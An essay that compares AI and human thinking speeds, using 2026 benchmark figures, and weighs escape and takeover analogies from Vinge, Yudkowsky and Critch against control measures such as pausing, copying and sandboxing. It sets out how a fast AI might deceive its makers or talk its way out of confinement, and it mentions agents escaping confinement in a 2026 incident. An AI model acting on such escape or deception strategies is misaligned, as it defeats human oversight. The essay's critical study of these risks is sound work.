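Part of the dispute was over what "transistor operation" means in the book. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has roughly 5,000 logic gates with four transistors in each, so if the phrase means 1,000 individual transistors each switching once, that is too few for even one multiplication. Defenders read it as 1,000 clock ticks, with as many transistors working in parallel as the job requires. A multiplication takes about 8 ticks, so 1,000 ticks allow 125 multiplications in a row, which may well be enough to reproduce what one neuron does between spikes. The book's division gives 10,000 only on this second reading.

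The critic who had called the claim utterly false then withdrew his objection, because the argument from power density had persuaded him that the passage pointed in the right direction. Another participant thought he had given in too easily, and would not rule out that doing a neuron's work could take billions of transistor operations.

He probably did concede too much. The power argument makes 10,000 a reasonable figure for what someone could eventually build. But the book says the figure holds even for modern hardware. That is true of the transistors, but timing the machines people have built from them shows that the machines fall short of it.

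### Measured speeds in late 2026

*Claude Fable 5.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a speed of 62.2 tokens a second for Anthropic's model of that name, released in September 2026. The firm measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54. Other large models run at similar speeds. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 78.1. GPT-4 produced about 8 tokens a second in April 2023, so the leading models have become roughly seven times as fast in three and a half years.

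Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price per token.

Specialized chips are much faster. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, which keeps much of the data traffic that slows ordinary clusters on a single chip. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, a figure verified by Artificial Analysis. This was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest provider, which used ordinary GPUs. That implies the GPU provider reached about 146 tokens a second, within the range Erdil's model had given for the older H100.

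Smaller models run faster still. In October 2024 Cerebras announced a speed of 2,100 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists 17,000 tokens a second for a custom chip by the start-up Taalas, which seems to be the highest figure for any language model. That chip comes closest to the engineer's proposal to shape the hardware to the network. However, the network is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that cannot do most of what Claude or GPT-6 can.

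Companies run models at speeds near 50 tokens a second partly out of habit. According to Epoch AI, companies a few years ago considered a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, at about 10 tokens a second. That standard stopped making sense once models began to reason at length before answering and to work as agents, whose output mostly goes to other programs. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature limits machines to the speed of human thought. He suggests picturing a virtual-reality headset, which redraws its scene every 10 milliseconds, rather than a chatbot typing out its reply.

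### Faster than a person doing what?

We can calculate the speed gap by dividing a machine's token rate by a human rate for speaking, reading, thinking or typing. The table takes the first three human rates from Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), which collected them from psychological research, and the typing rate from an offhand estimate by Erdil.

| Human activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips |
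|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing quickly | 60 | 1.3 | 47 times faster | 740 times faster |
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 17 times faster | 280 times faster |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 9 times faster | 150 times faster |
| Thinking, counting the words that come to mind | 380 | 8.4 | 7 times faster | 120 times faster |
| Thinking, with each thought written out in full | 4,200 | 93 | a third slower | 11 times faster |

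The last two rows describe the same thinking. People think in flashes of a few words, and writing those flashes out as complete sentences takes about ten times as many words. The same model is either 47 times faster than a person or somewhat slower, depending on the row.

Human typing speed is a fair comparison for clerical work, but it overstates the machine's advantage in work like writing a novel, where typing isn't what takes the time. Steinhardt instead uses 380 words a minute, because people read, listen and think in fragments at close to that rate. He acknowledges that this can understate the machine's advantage, since a model's text is both its thinking and its finished product, which is sometimes code or a referenced argument that a person would take much longer to write. It can also overstate the advantage, because models are wordy and each of their words conveys less than one of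 ours.

Tokens per second also leaves out how many tokens a job takes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows the model taking 19.2 minutes per task at its maximum effort setting and 9.4 minutes at the next one down, with nearly the same output speed at both. At the maximum setting, the model writes about twice as much and scores 57 instead of 55 on the firm's intelligence index.

Timing whole tasks that both a person and a machine can finish avoids these problems, but the ratio changes with the task. Erdil pointed out that computers are more than ten orders of magnitude faster than people at multiplying whole numbers, but little more than one order of magnitude faster at producing text. In 1997, chess programs on a home computer needed far more time than the best players to match their play, so the ratio was below 1. One of Erdil's critics proposed comparing speeds on the hardest tasks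 that both can do, and put language models at 10 to 100 times human speed by that standard. This definition is better than any based on clocks or tokens, but it leaves out tasks that only one side can do, where the difference is a quality gap.

### One fast mind or ten thousand ordinary ones

Erdil would rather people compared throughput, the total work a system does per second across all copies running in parallel. AI's advantage in throughput is much larger and nobody disputes it, but people can easily mistake high throughput for a fast mind.

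In September 2026 Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Their combined working time was

10,000 × 88 hours = 880,000 hours ≈ 100 years

so the company fitted about a hundred agent-years into less than four days. A single mind with a speed gap of 10,000 would also get a hundred years of thinking out of those 88 hours. The totals are equal, but the fast mind could spend its hundredth year building on the ninety-nine before it. No agent at OpenAI had anything like that. If the agents ran at the speed of GPT-6 Astra, which is about 6 times a person's by Steinhardt's yardstick, each had at most about 23 days of subjective time, and no chain of reasoning could be longer than that, even if the agents passed it from one to another.

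Whether thinkers are faster or just more numerous hardly matters for a search that divides into many separate attempts, and the result shows how much parallel work can achieve. One of Erdil's critics argued that the difference matters for history as a whole, because when each discovery depends on the last, faster thinkers speed up the sequence but adding more thinkers does not straightforwardly do so.

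Operators can trade copies of a model for speed, within limits. Steinhardt calculated that they can replace *k*<sup>3</sup> copies with a single copy that runs *k*<sup>2</sup> times faster. With *k* = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 ordinary copies, and total output falls to a fifth. He expected this to work for speedups of at least 100. Erdil later found that, on ordinary hardware, it stops working at much lower speedups because of delays between chips.

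### What forecasters expected

Steinhardt forecast in 2023 that language models in 2030 would think 5 times as fast as people, with a likely range of 0.5 to 20, and that operators could raise this to 125 by accepting lower throughput. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 already run at 6 to 7 times human speed by the same measure, so the leading models passed his central estimate about four years early, though they are well inside his range. Kimi K2.6 has almost reached the 125 figure, at nearly 120 times human speed, but it did so by running on a different kind of chip, made by Cerebras, rather than by accepting lower throughput.

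*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI researchers running at about 30 times human speed and later 50 times during 2027. Its forecasters estimate that a person thinks at roughly 10 tokens a second, so these speeds are about 300 and 500 tokens a second. As ordinarily sold, the leading models run at 5 or 6 times human speed by that measure. Cerebras has shown that hardware can run a trillion-parameter model twice as fast as the scenario requires, so 50 times human speed is a fairly modest assumption. The scenario's bolder assumption is that models this fast will also be good enough to do the research.

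A commenter on Erdil's post who rejected the clock-speed calculation still expected AIs that work 10 to 100 times faster than people. His example was an AI founding a company, which would look up the tax law, write the job advertisement and revise the prototype at that pace, except when it had to wait for other people or the physical world. His range, the *AI 2027* figures and the best measurements on large models all fall between 10 and a few hundred times human speed. The ratios in the thousands and millions are for hardware that nobody has built, or for models too weak to matter here.

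| Speed gap | Where it comes from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Critch | One tick of a clock does the work of one neural spike |
| 1 to 2 million | An engineer's reply to Erdil | Someone builds a separate circuit for every parameter |
| 100,000 | Power density, in another reply to Erdil | All the extra power per cubic centimetre becomes speed |
| 10,000 | Yudkowsky and Soares | A spike takes 1,000 ticks, and a machine needs as many steps for a thought as a brain |
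| About 2,000 | Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip, from AI := Driven | A person thinks 380 words a minute, and a small model's words count as much as a person's |
| 125 | Steinhardt, upper figure for 2030 | Operators accept a fifth of the total output |
| About 120 | Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips, from VentureBeat | A person thinks 380 words a minute |
| 10 to 100 | A commenter on Erdil's post | The AI can do the whole job, and waiting does not count |
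| 30 to 50 | *AI 2027*, for 2027 | A person thinks about 10 tokens a second |
| 6 to 7 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, from Artificial Analysis | A person thinks 380 words a minute |
| 5 | Steinhardt, central figure for 2030 | Operators run the chips for maximum total output |

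## What follows if the designers seem frozen to the mind they built?

By the best measurements, large language models think 6 to 120 times as fast as people, depending on the hardware. Three well-known analogies assume far larger speed gaps. In each, the makers are so slow that they seem almost frozen to the mind they made, and the conclusion is that they will lose control of it. The reasoning differs in each analogy, and only some of the steps depend on such a large gap.

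### Vinge's prisoner and the helpful advice

Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines threatened the existing order, but he proposed to make them safe with physical barriers or built-in rules. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, aimed the story of the prisoner at the barriers. With the unstated steps written in, his argument runs:

1. The owners want the machine's work, so some of what it writes has to reach them.
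2. The machine is at least as able as a person and thinks a million times faster.
3. In a few years of its own time, such a mind could compose "helpful advice" that would also happen to set it free.
4. It wants to be free.
5. The owners therefore cannot both use the machine and keep it confined.

In a slightly changed version of the essay, published that winter, Vinge's prisoner simply finds "a way to escape". The first wording is better because it includes the method. A prisoner who escapes by giving advice has to overcome the owners' judgement, and thicker walls don't make that harder.

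The third step needs a much smaller speed gap than Vinge assumed. Suppose the escape takes a hundred messages and the owners spend a minute reading each one. The reading takes an hour and forty minutes whatever the speed gap, because the prisoner has to wait for the owners. A larger ratio only gives the prisoner more time to think about each reply. At a ratio of 50 it has 50 minutes, which is already a long time to spend on one message, and at a ratio of a million it has almost two years.

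Extra speed also doesn't give the prisoner any more evidence about the owners. At Vinge's ratio, five years of plotting last 2 minutes and 38 seconds outside. A person speaking at an ordinary pace says about 420 words in that time, so the prisoner would have roughly a page of conversation to study over those five years.

Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within weeks of outside time. Later in the essay, he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which at his ratio is a day or two of outside time. An escape that takes minutes or hours would be over before either limit, but a plan that needs ages of thought may not be.

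Drexler also proposed building rules into the machine. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. This argument doesn't depend on speed, and it also answers an objection to the argument about the prisoner. Owners could keep the prisoner from escaping by ignoring all its advice, but a rival who took the advice would get ahead of them.

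In later work, Drexler proposed that developers avoid building a mind that would need to be confined. They would instead teach specialised systems only what each task requires, and no system would combine broad knowledge of the world with long-range goals of its own.

### Humanity as the fast mind

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) puts the whole human race in the prisoner's position. In the story, the average IQ is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, some becoming 256 times brighter and others 256 times dimmer. The changes are evenly spaced only when observed from near the Earth. People start to read them as binary digits.

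The bits come in groups of 32, and after 16,384 bits the sequence begins to repeat with small differences, as neighbouring rows of a picture would. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when people have 4,194,304 bits, enough for a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. A new grid then arrives every ten years, each the next frame of a film. The first 128 bits of the second grid rule out one of the two leading theories and support the other, that the grids show objects in a space of five dimensions. People have to correct their equations of motion after the third grid, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

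Millennia later they understand that it shows tentacled beings trying to teach them the word "rock". By now the humans are reasonably certain that their universe is a simulation on these beings' computer, and they worry that such powerful beings are so dim. They decide to escape, and to seem stupid until they do. The aliens take another million years to explain how to signal back. The humans then study the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' network, and use it to get their own machines built in the outer world. The aliens never suspect anything. Since the aliens began speaking to humanity, three days have passed for them and half a billion years for the humans.

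The speed gap is therefore

500,000,000 × 365 / 3 ≈ 61 billion

The story's ratio of roughly 60 billion is about 6,000 times Critch's 10 million and 30,000 times that of the fastest machine Erdil's critic could design on paper. The 2024 film of the story equates a million human years with 167 minutes of alien footage, which lowers the ratio to about 3 billion.

At such ratios, whether a channel is narrow depends on whose clock one uses. The humans find one bit a second painfully slow, but if they answered at that rate, the aliens would receive about 60 billion bits in each of their own seconds, more than any guard could read.

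As an argument, the story comes to this:

1. A large and able civilisation can learn far more from a little data than its makers expect.
2. With a big enough speed gap, it has ages to work on whatever they send.
3. It has reason to fear them, and so to appear harmless.
4. The makers see only a short conversation with what seem to be simple creatures.
5. They therefore connect it to their own world before they have any grounds for suspicion.

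Yudkowsky drew his explicit moral from the first premise. He held that even Einstein used his evidence very poorly, and that a superintelligence might think of general relativity after seeing a few frames of a falling apple. The danger appears only in the second half of the story.

Much of the story's persuasive force comes from reversing the roles. Several readers didn't realize that the humans stood for the AI until they were well into the story or at its end. By then they had sided with the humans and assumed that anyone in that position would want to get out. Readers thus supply the AI's motive themselves, even though it is the premise that most needs support.

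One commenter did question it, and thought most people would sooner worship the beings who ran their world than attack them. Another replied that an AI would not come with a built-in concern for people, and that makers who can restrict its power stand in the way of whatever goal it has, because power helps with almost any goal. Whether or not it is right, that reply doesn't draw on the story.

A third reader summed up the lesson sarcastically: if we build something as clever as billions of geniuses, run it a hundred trillion times faster than ourselves, give it a universe to develop in and then ignore it, we could be in danger, so let's not. The response was that avoiding this fatal mistake would not make us safe from the others. That is logically correct, but it also means that the extreme case is no evidence about the moderate ones, which people will meet first.

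### Critch's nearly motionless humans

Critch came to his comparison after about twelve years of arguing that AI could destroy humanity. People kept asking him for a single story of how it would happen. When he gave one, they thought of a way to prevent that scenario and went back to seeing no risk until he told them another.

So he starts with speed. He gives his figure of 10 million, then shows a half-minute video of a train pulling into a station, slowed down 100 times by his account, in which the people hardly move. He then asks the listener to imagine one year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act 10 million times faster than people. Throughout those 10 million subjective years, humans would stand about like plants or rocks, made of material that an AI could use for something else.

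His three premises are that machines will think 10 million times faster than humans, that they will also act faster, and that a digital civilisation would care about humans roughly as much as people care about plants and insects. He concludes that a year would be so long for such machines that humans could die in a great many ways, so blocking any one of them is little comfort.

One reader checked the slowdown. The artist had filmed at 1,300 frames a second and the video plays at 50, which gives

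1,300 / 50 = 26

The reader added that the video lasts about 120 seconds. If it were slowed by a factor of 100, the train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds, while a factor of 26 gives a more believable 4.6 seconds.

Both figures are far below 10 million. Two minutes of film slowed by that much would cover 12 microseconds of real time, in which a hand moving at a metre a second travels about a hundredth of a millimetre, so the viewer would see a still image. The video happens to represent real machines much better than the number Critch quotes with it. A ratio of 26 is close to the 30 that *AI 2027* gives its AI researchers, and 100 is close to the 120 for Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips.

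| Speed gap | Case | One spoken word lasts | An eight-hour night lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Leading models as sold in late 2026 | about 2 seconds | 2 days |
| 26 | Critch's video, by the reader's count | 10 seconds | 9 days |
| 100 | Critch's video, as he described it | 38 seconds | 33 days |
| 1 million | Vinge's prisoner | 4 days | about 900 years |
| 10 million | Critch's figure for chips | 6 weeks | about 9,000 years |
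| 61 billion | *That Alien Message* | about 700 years | 56 million years |

In his informal trial on about 30 people, Critch found that everyone seemed more thoughtful once he said that humans might be to AI as plants are to humans. He noticed more engagement among the half who saw the video, which is useful to someone who has to explain the subject but is weak evidence even about persuasion. Critch gave the explanation and judged the reactions himself, knowing who had seen the video. He mentioned no random assignment and gave no counts. He would have noticed the same difference if he had shown the video mainly to people who already seemed interested, or had started using it after his explanation had improved with practice. He also had no group that heard a different argument for the same length of time.

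With groups this small, chance alone can produce a large difference. Suppose 10 of 15 viewers and 5 of the other 15 had come up with ideas of their own. Even if the video had no effect, a split at least this uneven would turn up about one time in seven.

The reader who doubted that engaged listeners form an accurate picture asked for at least one concrete thing that a fast AI could do and people could not. The best answer was that it could talk to many people at once, considering each sentence from several angles and looking things up without anyone noticing a pause. If it thought 50 times as fast as a person, it could hold about 50 conversations and give each as much thought as a person gives to one. The reader accepted that this was a real advantage, but replied that using it would still depend on slow humans at every stage.

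The critic had a better case against the premise about action, because machinery does not speed up with the mind that controls it. A moving part's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a robot that moves 100 times faster needs 10,000 times the energy for the same movement.

### What real makers can do

A critic who writes as titotal made the most damaging objection to *That Alien Message* when the film appeared. The humans in the story have a whole universe to compute with and experiment in, while an AI has only what its owners give it. Humanity will have more computing power than the AI until the AI has taken over part of the world, and getting that far is much of the difficulty. On this view, the story misleads by giving the fast mind thousands of years of research, because a real AI would have no laboratory for most of that time.

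A reader of the original raised a similar problem in 2008, arguing that the story's Einsteins could decode the grids because a rich world had trained their minds, and that an uploaded Einstein who received only one frame a decade would go mad. Another reader replied that an AI with even read-only access to the internet would have all of humanity's knowledge to work from, so the comparison roughly holds.

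The reply is right about knowledge, and more clearly so now that developers train language models on a large part of what people have written. It doesn't answer titotal's point about experiments. As for computing power, titotal is right about who owns it, but OpenAI's 10,000 agents show that the share AI gets is no longer small. The owners will give AI computing power willingly because they want the research.

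Vinge's masters also never think of stopping the prisoner's clock. The owners of a program can pause it, and a paused program thinks nothing at all, however fast its chips are. They could run the machine for a minute, stop it, and read some of what it wrote before starting it again. What this costs depends on the ratio. Suppose the machine thinks at *r* times the human rate of 380 words a minute, and *k* people who each read 300 words a minute check a fraction *f* of its text. With the pauses counted in, the speed gap that remains is

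*r* / (1 + 1.27 × *f* × *r* / *k*)

If ten readers check a twentieth of the text, a speed ratio of 50 falls to 38, which many owners would accept. A ratio of 10 million falls to about 160. Vinge's argument about competition fully applies in that case, since a rival who skipped the pauses would be more than 60,000 times faster than one who kept them. Checking also requires the readers to understand the text.

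Safeguards outside the machine also have drawbacks. One reader of *That Alien Message* expected that by 2050 the authorities would watch communications, supercomputers and laboratories closely enough to contain an escaped AI. Another replied that just one of the measures the first reader listed would end 99% of bacteriological research.

The makers can also pause the project. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether AI is close to improving itself in a runaway loop, and whether to slow or stop progress before it does. Yudkowsky's aliens could not have had that discussion because they did not know they had made anything dangerous.

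The stories also leave out the designers' ability to copy the mind. Vinge's prisoner is held in one house and needs to escape only once. The makers of an AI can run a thousand copies, give each a different chance to escape, and see which ones try. They can also record everything the machine writes and examine the numbers it consists of, though they often cannot interpret them. The aliens ran a universe but did none of this, and looked only at the answers they received from it.

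Makers can even decide what the mind believes. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010) proposes raising AIs in simulated worlds that they would not want to escape, because they would not believe they were in a prison, and in their world that belief would count as irrational. But the humans in Yudkowsky's earlier story work out that they live in a simulation. It is unclear whether real minds could do this, but in practice developers have given up the advantage of keeping AIs ignorant of their situation. They train language models on internet text that includes descriptions of AI companies and the tests they run, as well as stories about AIs that escape from boxes.

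*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) adds building in stages. Developers would put small societies of AIs into simulated worlds, then scale up the designs that learn other agents' values and act on them. In the final test, one agent would win decisive power over its world and have to choose between saving and destroying it, without knowing the world was simulated. The proposal closely resembles *That Alien Message*, except that the makers expect betrayal and have arranged to observe it.

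Titotal thought stages would come about even without such a plan. The aliens in the story have never dealt with a simulated civilisation, whereas people will have built a long series of weaker AIs, and several rival ones, before any AI can take over. Some of the weaker ones will misbehave, which will warn people of the danger. In titotal's rewriting, the aliens begin with a threat, saying that the last people they contacted meddled with their network and killed some of them, so this time they are watching.

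In 2008 a reader made the point with aircraft, asking whether anyone could have built jets without first building propeller planes. The reader did not find this reassuring, because people developing a technology by trial and error would set off any trap in their path. Someone else added that mistakes do more damage as the technology becomes more powerful.

Both sides can find support in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It was the kind of warning titotal predicted, from AI that was nowhere near able to take over the world. The agents also escaped confinement, even though they probably thought less than ten times as fast as their owners.

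### A human mind, only faster

Other critics accept the difference in speed but object to how the AI's mind is portrayed. One complained that Critch's video suggests an AI that sees the world as a human does, only faster, and preferred examples in which an AI divides up the world differently from people, because these lead directly to the problem of telling it what we want. According to a further comment, policymakers who hear a quick argument about AI risk tend to propose quick remedies, such as making the AI think like a human or giving it a place on the team so that it won't feel a need to work against its operators. These remedies would be sensible for a fast colleague but may be useless if the AI is not like one.

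A defender of the video replied that speed is the safer assumption because an AI would have a speed advantage in most possible futures, whatever its mind is like. The popular comparison with gorillas and ants, for which humans show little respect, depends on many assumptions about how an AI's mind works.

The defence is fair, but Critch's conclusion also needs an assumption about the mind, that AI will care about us as little as we care about plants. Without that assumption, the machine might simply be fast. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao also thinks about AI in terms of time, which he chose because it is not a human trait. He reports that this gives him no unusual fears. Critch and Rao both start from time but differ in what they assume about motives.

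Vinge agreed with the critics. He remarked that most speculation about superintelligence seems to be based on minds that are merely fast, and thought people would make better guesses by considering minds that were more than fast. He used the prisoner to argue that if people could not confine even a sped-up human, they had little hope of confining anything better.

*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* predicted that AI's advantage in speed would take off first and its advantage in capacity later. Events have not followed that order. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents were probably only a few times faster than a human mathematician, and the bigger differences were how many of them there were and how much they had read. An analogy in which the machine differs from a human only in speed therefore exaggerates the smallest of the differences seen so far.

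### With the ratio at 50

A commenter on Critch's post found a speed ratio of 10 million implausible but 100 entirely plausible, and thought the argument mostly works at the lower figure. Another explained why by comparing the situation to a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year to think but has a very secure room to meet in. The room would not make up for the missing days. At a ratio of 50, the slower side gets a week, which is hardly better.

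Smaller gaps in speed would also strain institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century of progress packed into a decade, a ratio of 10, with some parts of life speeding up more than others. At that ratio, a parliament that needs two years to pass a law would see twenty years' worth of change in the meantime.

Vinge's conclusion survives at a speed ratio of 50, but in a weaker form. If a machine is as able as its owners and wants to get out, they cannot count on keeping it confined while relying on their own judgement of its advice. There is a little evidence for this even at a ratio of 1. A reader of *That Alien Message* recalled that Yudkowsky once played a confined AI and persuaded the person playing his jailer to release him. Nobody's safety depended on the game, but speed cannot have been the reason he won. Vinge's "little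 doubt" is too confident at 50, because the owners have time to consult each other and pause the machine.

*That Alien Message* changes more. At a ratio of 10 million, its three alien days would last about 82,000 years, and a new frame would arrive roughly every fourteen hours. At a ratio of 50, the three days would last five months, and about four frames would arrive each second. At either ratio, nobody could spend a decade on each frame or raise a generation of students to test theories on the next. The humans might still get out because there are billions of them and they are cleverer than the aliens, but the story would no longer be about speed.

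Critch's comparison of people to plants only works if the machine is about 10 million times faster than they are. If it were 50 times faster, people would look like the passengers in his video, slow but clearly going somewhere and able to interfere, so the machine could not treat them as part of the background. If someone took a second to reach the off switch, the machine would have the equivalent of 50 seconds to respond at the lower speed and almost four months at the higher one.

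## How far can fast thought go without slow experiments?

A machine that could do months of thinking while someone reaches for the off switch would still have only the evidence it started with. Yudkowsky has argued that such a machine might be able to infer a great deal from little evidence. In *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's simpler theory higher. He added that one frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

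It takes at least three video frames to show acceleration, because one frame gives only a position and two give only a speed. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about 5 millimetres between the first and second frames and about 16 millimetres between the second and third.

The step from there to general relativity is enormous, because the theory explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky thought it possible because Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces half a century before Einstein used it. A mind that explored mathematics for its own sake would therefore have the theory's main ingredient before it saw an apple.

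### How much one bit can tell

Yudkowsky was answering people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agreed, and said the limit is that one more bit, a single yes or no, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

This is easy to derive. Suppose that each hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 hold a share *p* of the total probability. If a 1 arrives, the others drop out, and they hold 1 − *p*. If a 0 arrives, the share that drops out is *p*. The expected loss is therefore

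*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals one half. A surprising bit can do more. If *p* is 0.99 and a 0 arrives, 99% of the probability goes at once, but this happens only one time in a hundred.

At best, ten bits can single out one of about a thousand equally likely hypotheses, and twenty bits can single out one of about a million. An uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits.

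To use this limit one also needs a list of hypotheses and a starting probability for each. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, supplies both:

1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data.
2. Give a program that is *L* bits long a starting weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so that each extra bit of length halves the weight.
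3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Predict the next bit from the combined weights of the programs that remain.

Suppose that programs for two theories of gravity both reproduce the whole video, and that one is 20 bits longer. The longer program starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, and as long as both theories predict the same pixels, no frame changes that ratio. It remains a candidate, though, and Yudkowsky claimed no more than that for general relativity. It can overtake the shorter program only through observations that the shorter one gets wrong.

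Nobody can carry out this procedure in full, because the list of programs is infinite and no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. Yudkowsky used it as an upper limit, and said he would bet that no mind will come close to it. He complained that people hear "there is a limit" and assume the limit is near. He wrote that a supernova's power output is also limited, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

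### Two apples and a breeze

The computational physicist titotal took the passage to claim that the frames would give a reason to believe the equations, since even a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's law. titotal granted that the first few frames carry a lot of information. Two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third suggests acceleration. After that the gains shrink fast, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

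According to Newton, all masses attract each other. If two apples of 0.1 kilograms each are half a metre apart, the force between them is

*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup> = (6.67 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons

which titotal gave as roughly 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. Even in a perfect vacuum, each apple would take about three quarters of an hour to move a tenth of a millimetre. Three frames span a fifteenth of a second, and in that time it would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

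A webcam would record two apples of slightly different mass falling side by side at the same rate, without moving towards each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep the idea, they would have to suppose an object outside the frame, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple and with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. A simpler explanation of the same frames is that the camera is on board an accelerating spaceship.

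When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a balance built for the purpose and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even harder to collect. It included an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight near the sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

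titotal also printed a picture of an apple and one of a field of grass, and invited readers to ponder how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Both were computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

### Short programs and rich pictures

Several commenters on the post defended Yudkowsky by counting bits. One guessed that a program stating general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. Another replied that the laws take fewer bits than the rest of the program. To predict pixels, a program also has to specify that there is a camera, where it is, and that it is on a planet with apples. Under Solomonoff's rule, each bit of that description lowers a program's weight as much as each bit of the laws, so the programs with the most weight might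 well have strange physics and a short description of the scene.

The first commenter replied that a gigabyte of video would plausibly be enough for both, and that needing a thousand times more would be surprising. A gigabyte is about 36 seconds of uncompressed webcam footage. Nobody in the discussion could check this guess, but if it is right, Yudkowsky understated the number of frames needed and was still right that very little video would be enough.

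They also disagreed about whether Einstein's theory is longer than Newton's. titotal pointed out that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is easier to program, and that for an apple in a room the schoolbook formula *F* = *mg* is simpler than either. A critic replied that titotal was confusing how easy a theory is to compute with and how briefly it can be stated, and that Einstein's equation might look short to a mind as familiar with curved geometry as we are with flat space. titotal accepted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the theory of electromagnetism, but not for someone who had seen three frames. The critic declined to defend the three-frame claim.

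Other commenters looked for more physics in the picture. The water droplets on the apple bend light, and the apple's shadows reveal the position and size of the light source. From the behaviour of light, one might work towards Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism and from there to relativity. But an ordinary camera records only three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue light, and nobody can recover a full spectrum from those. One commenter sketched how to start on the problem before finishing the post, then learned that the images were artificial and agreed that they probably contained no such clues.

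Yudkowsky is right that the number of bits is not the obstacle. But his example fails because, as he says in the same passage, a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. The calculation with the two apples shows that an apple's motion is in practice uncorrelated with the difference between the theories. By thinking longer, a mind can add theories to the list and work out what each predicts, but when two theories predict the same pixels, it can only choose the shorter one.

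How much a real AI could deduce is a separate question, because it would have far more data. titotal acknowledged this and expected an AI to work out the laws of physics from the existing experiments much faster than people did.

### Could a model with only old books find relativity?

The history of physics supports Yudkowsky better than the apple example does. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that the evidence gave physicists little reason to doubt Newton's theory of gravity when Einstein set out to replace it. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and astronomers blamed the one known discrepancy, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet that they named Vulcan. Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity, and he had the final equations in November 1915. Asimov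 Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* also recounts that his earlier theory, special relativity, and a rival theory by Hendrik Lorentz at first explained the known experiments about equally well.

So at least one mind has found the right theory of gravity well before the evidence required it. But Einstein had much more than three frames to work with, including Maxwell's equations, two centuries of precise astronomy, and a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, who knew Riemann's geometry.

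In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed giving an AI the same starting point. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the system gets all human knowledge from before 1911 and has to produce the theory of 1915 on its own.

*The Einstein Test* (2025) had already suggested testing machines on celebrated discoveries. In the version published in May 2026, experts choose a discovery and assemble what people knew before it, and the system trains only on that material. The system can then request experiments, and a human team supplies the results of any that were possible at the time. Where the obvious experiment was not feasible, the system can design its own. This is a fairer test of a scientist than the webcam because it measures thought and experiment together. Its designers warned against giving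 the system hints that look important only in hindsight.

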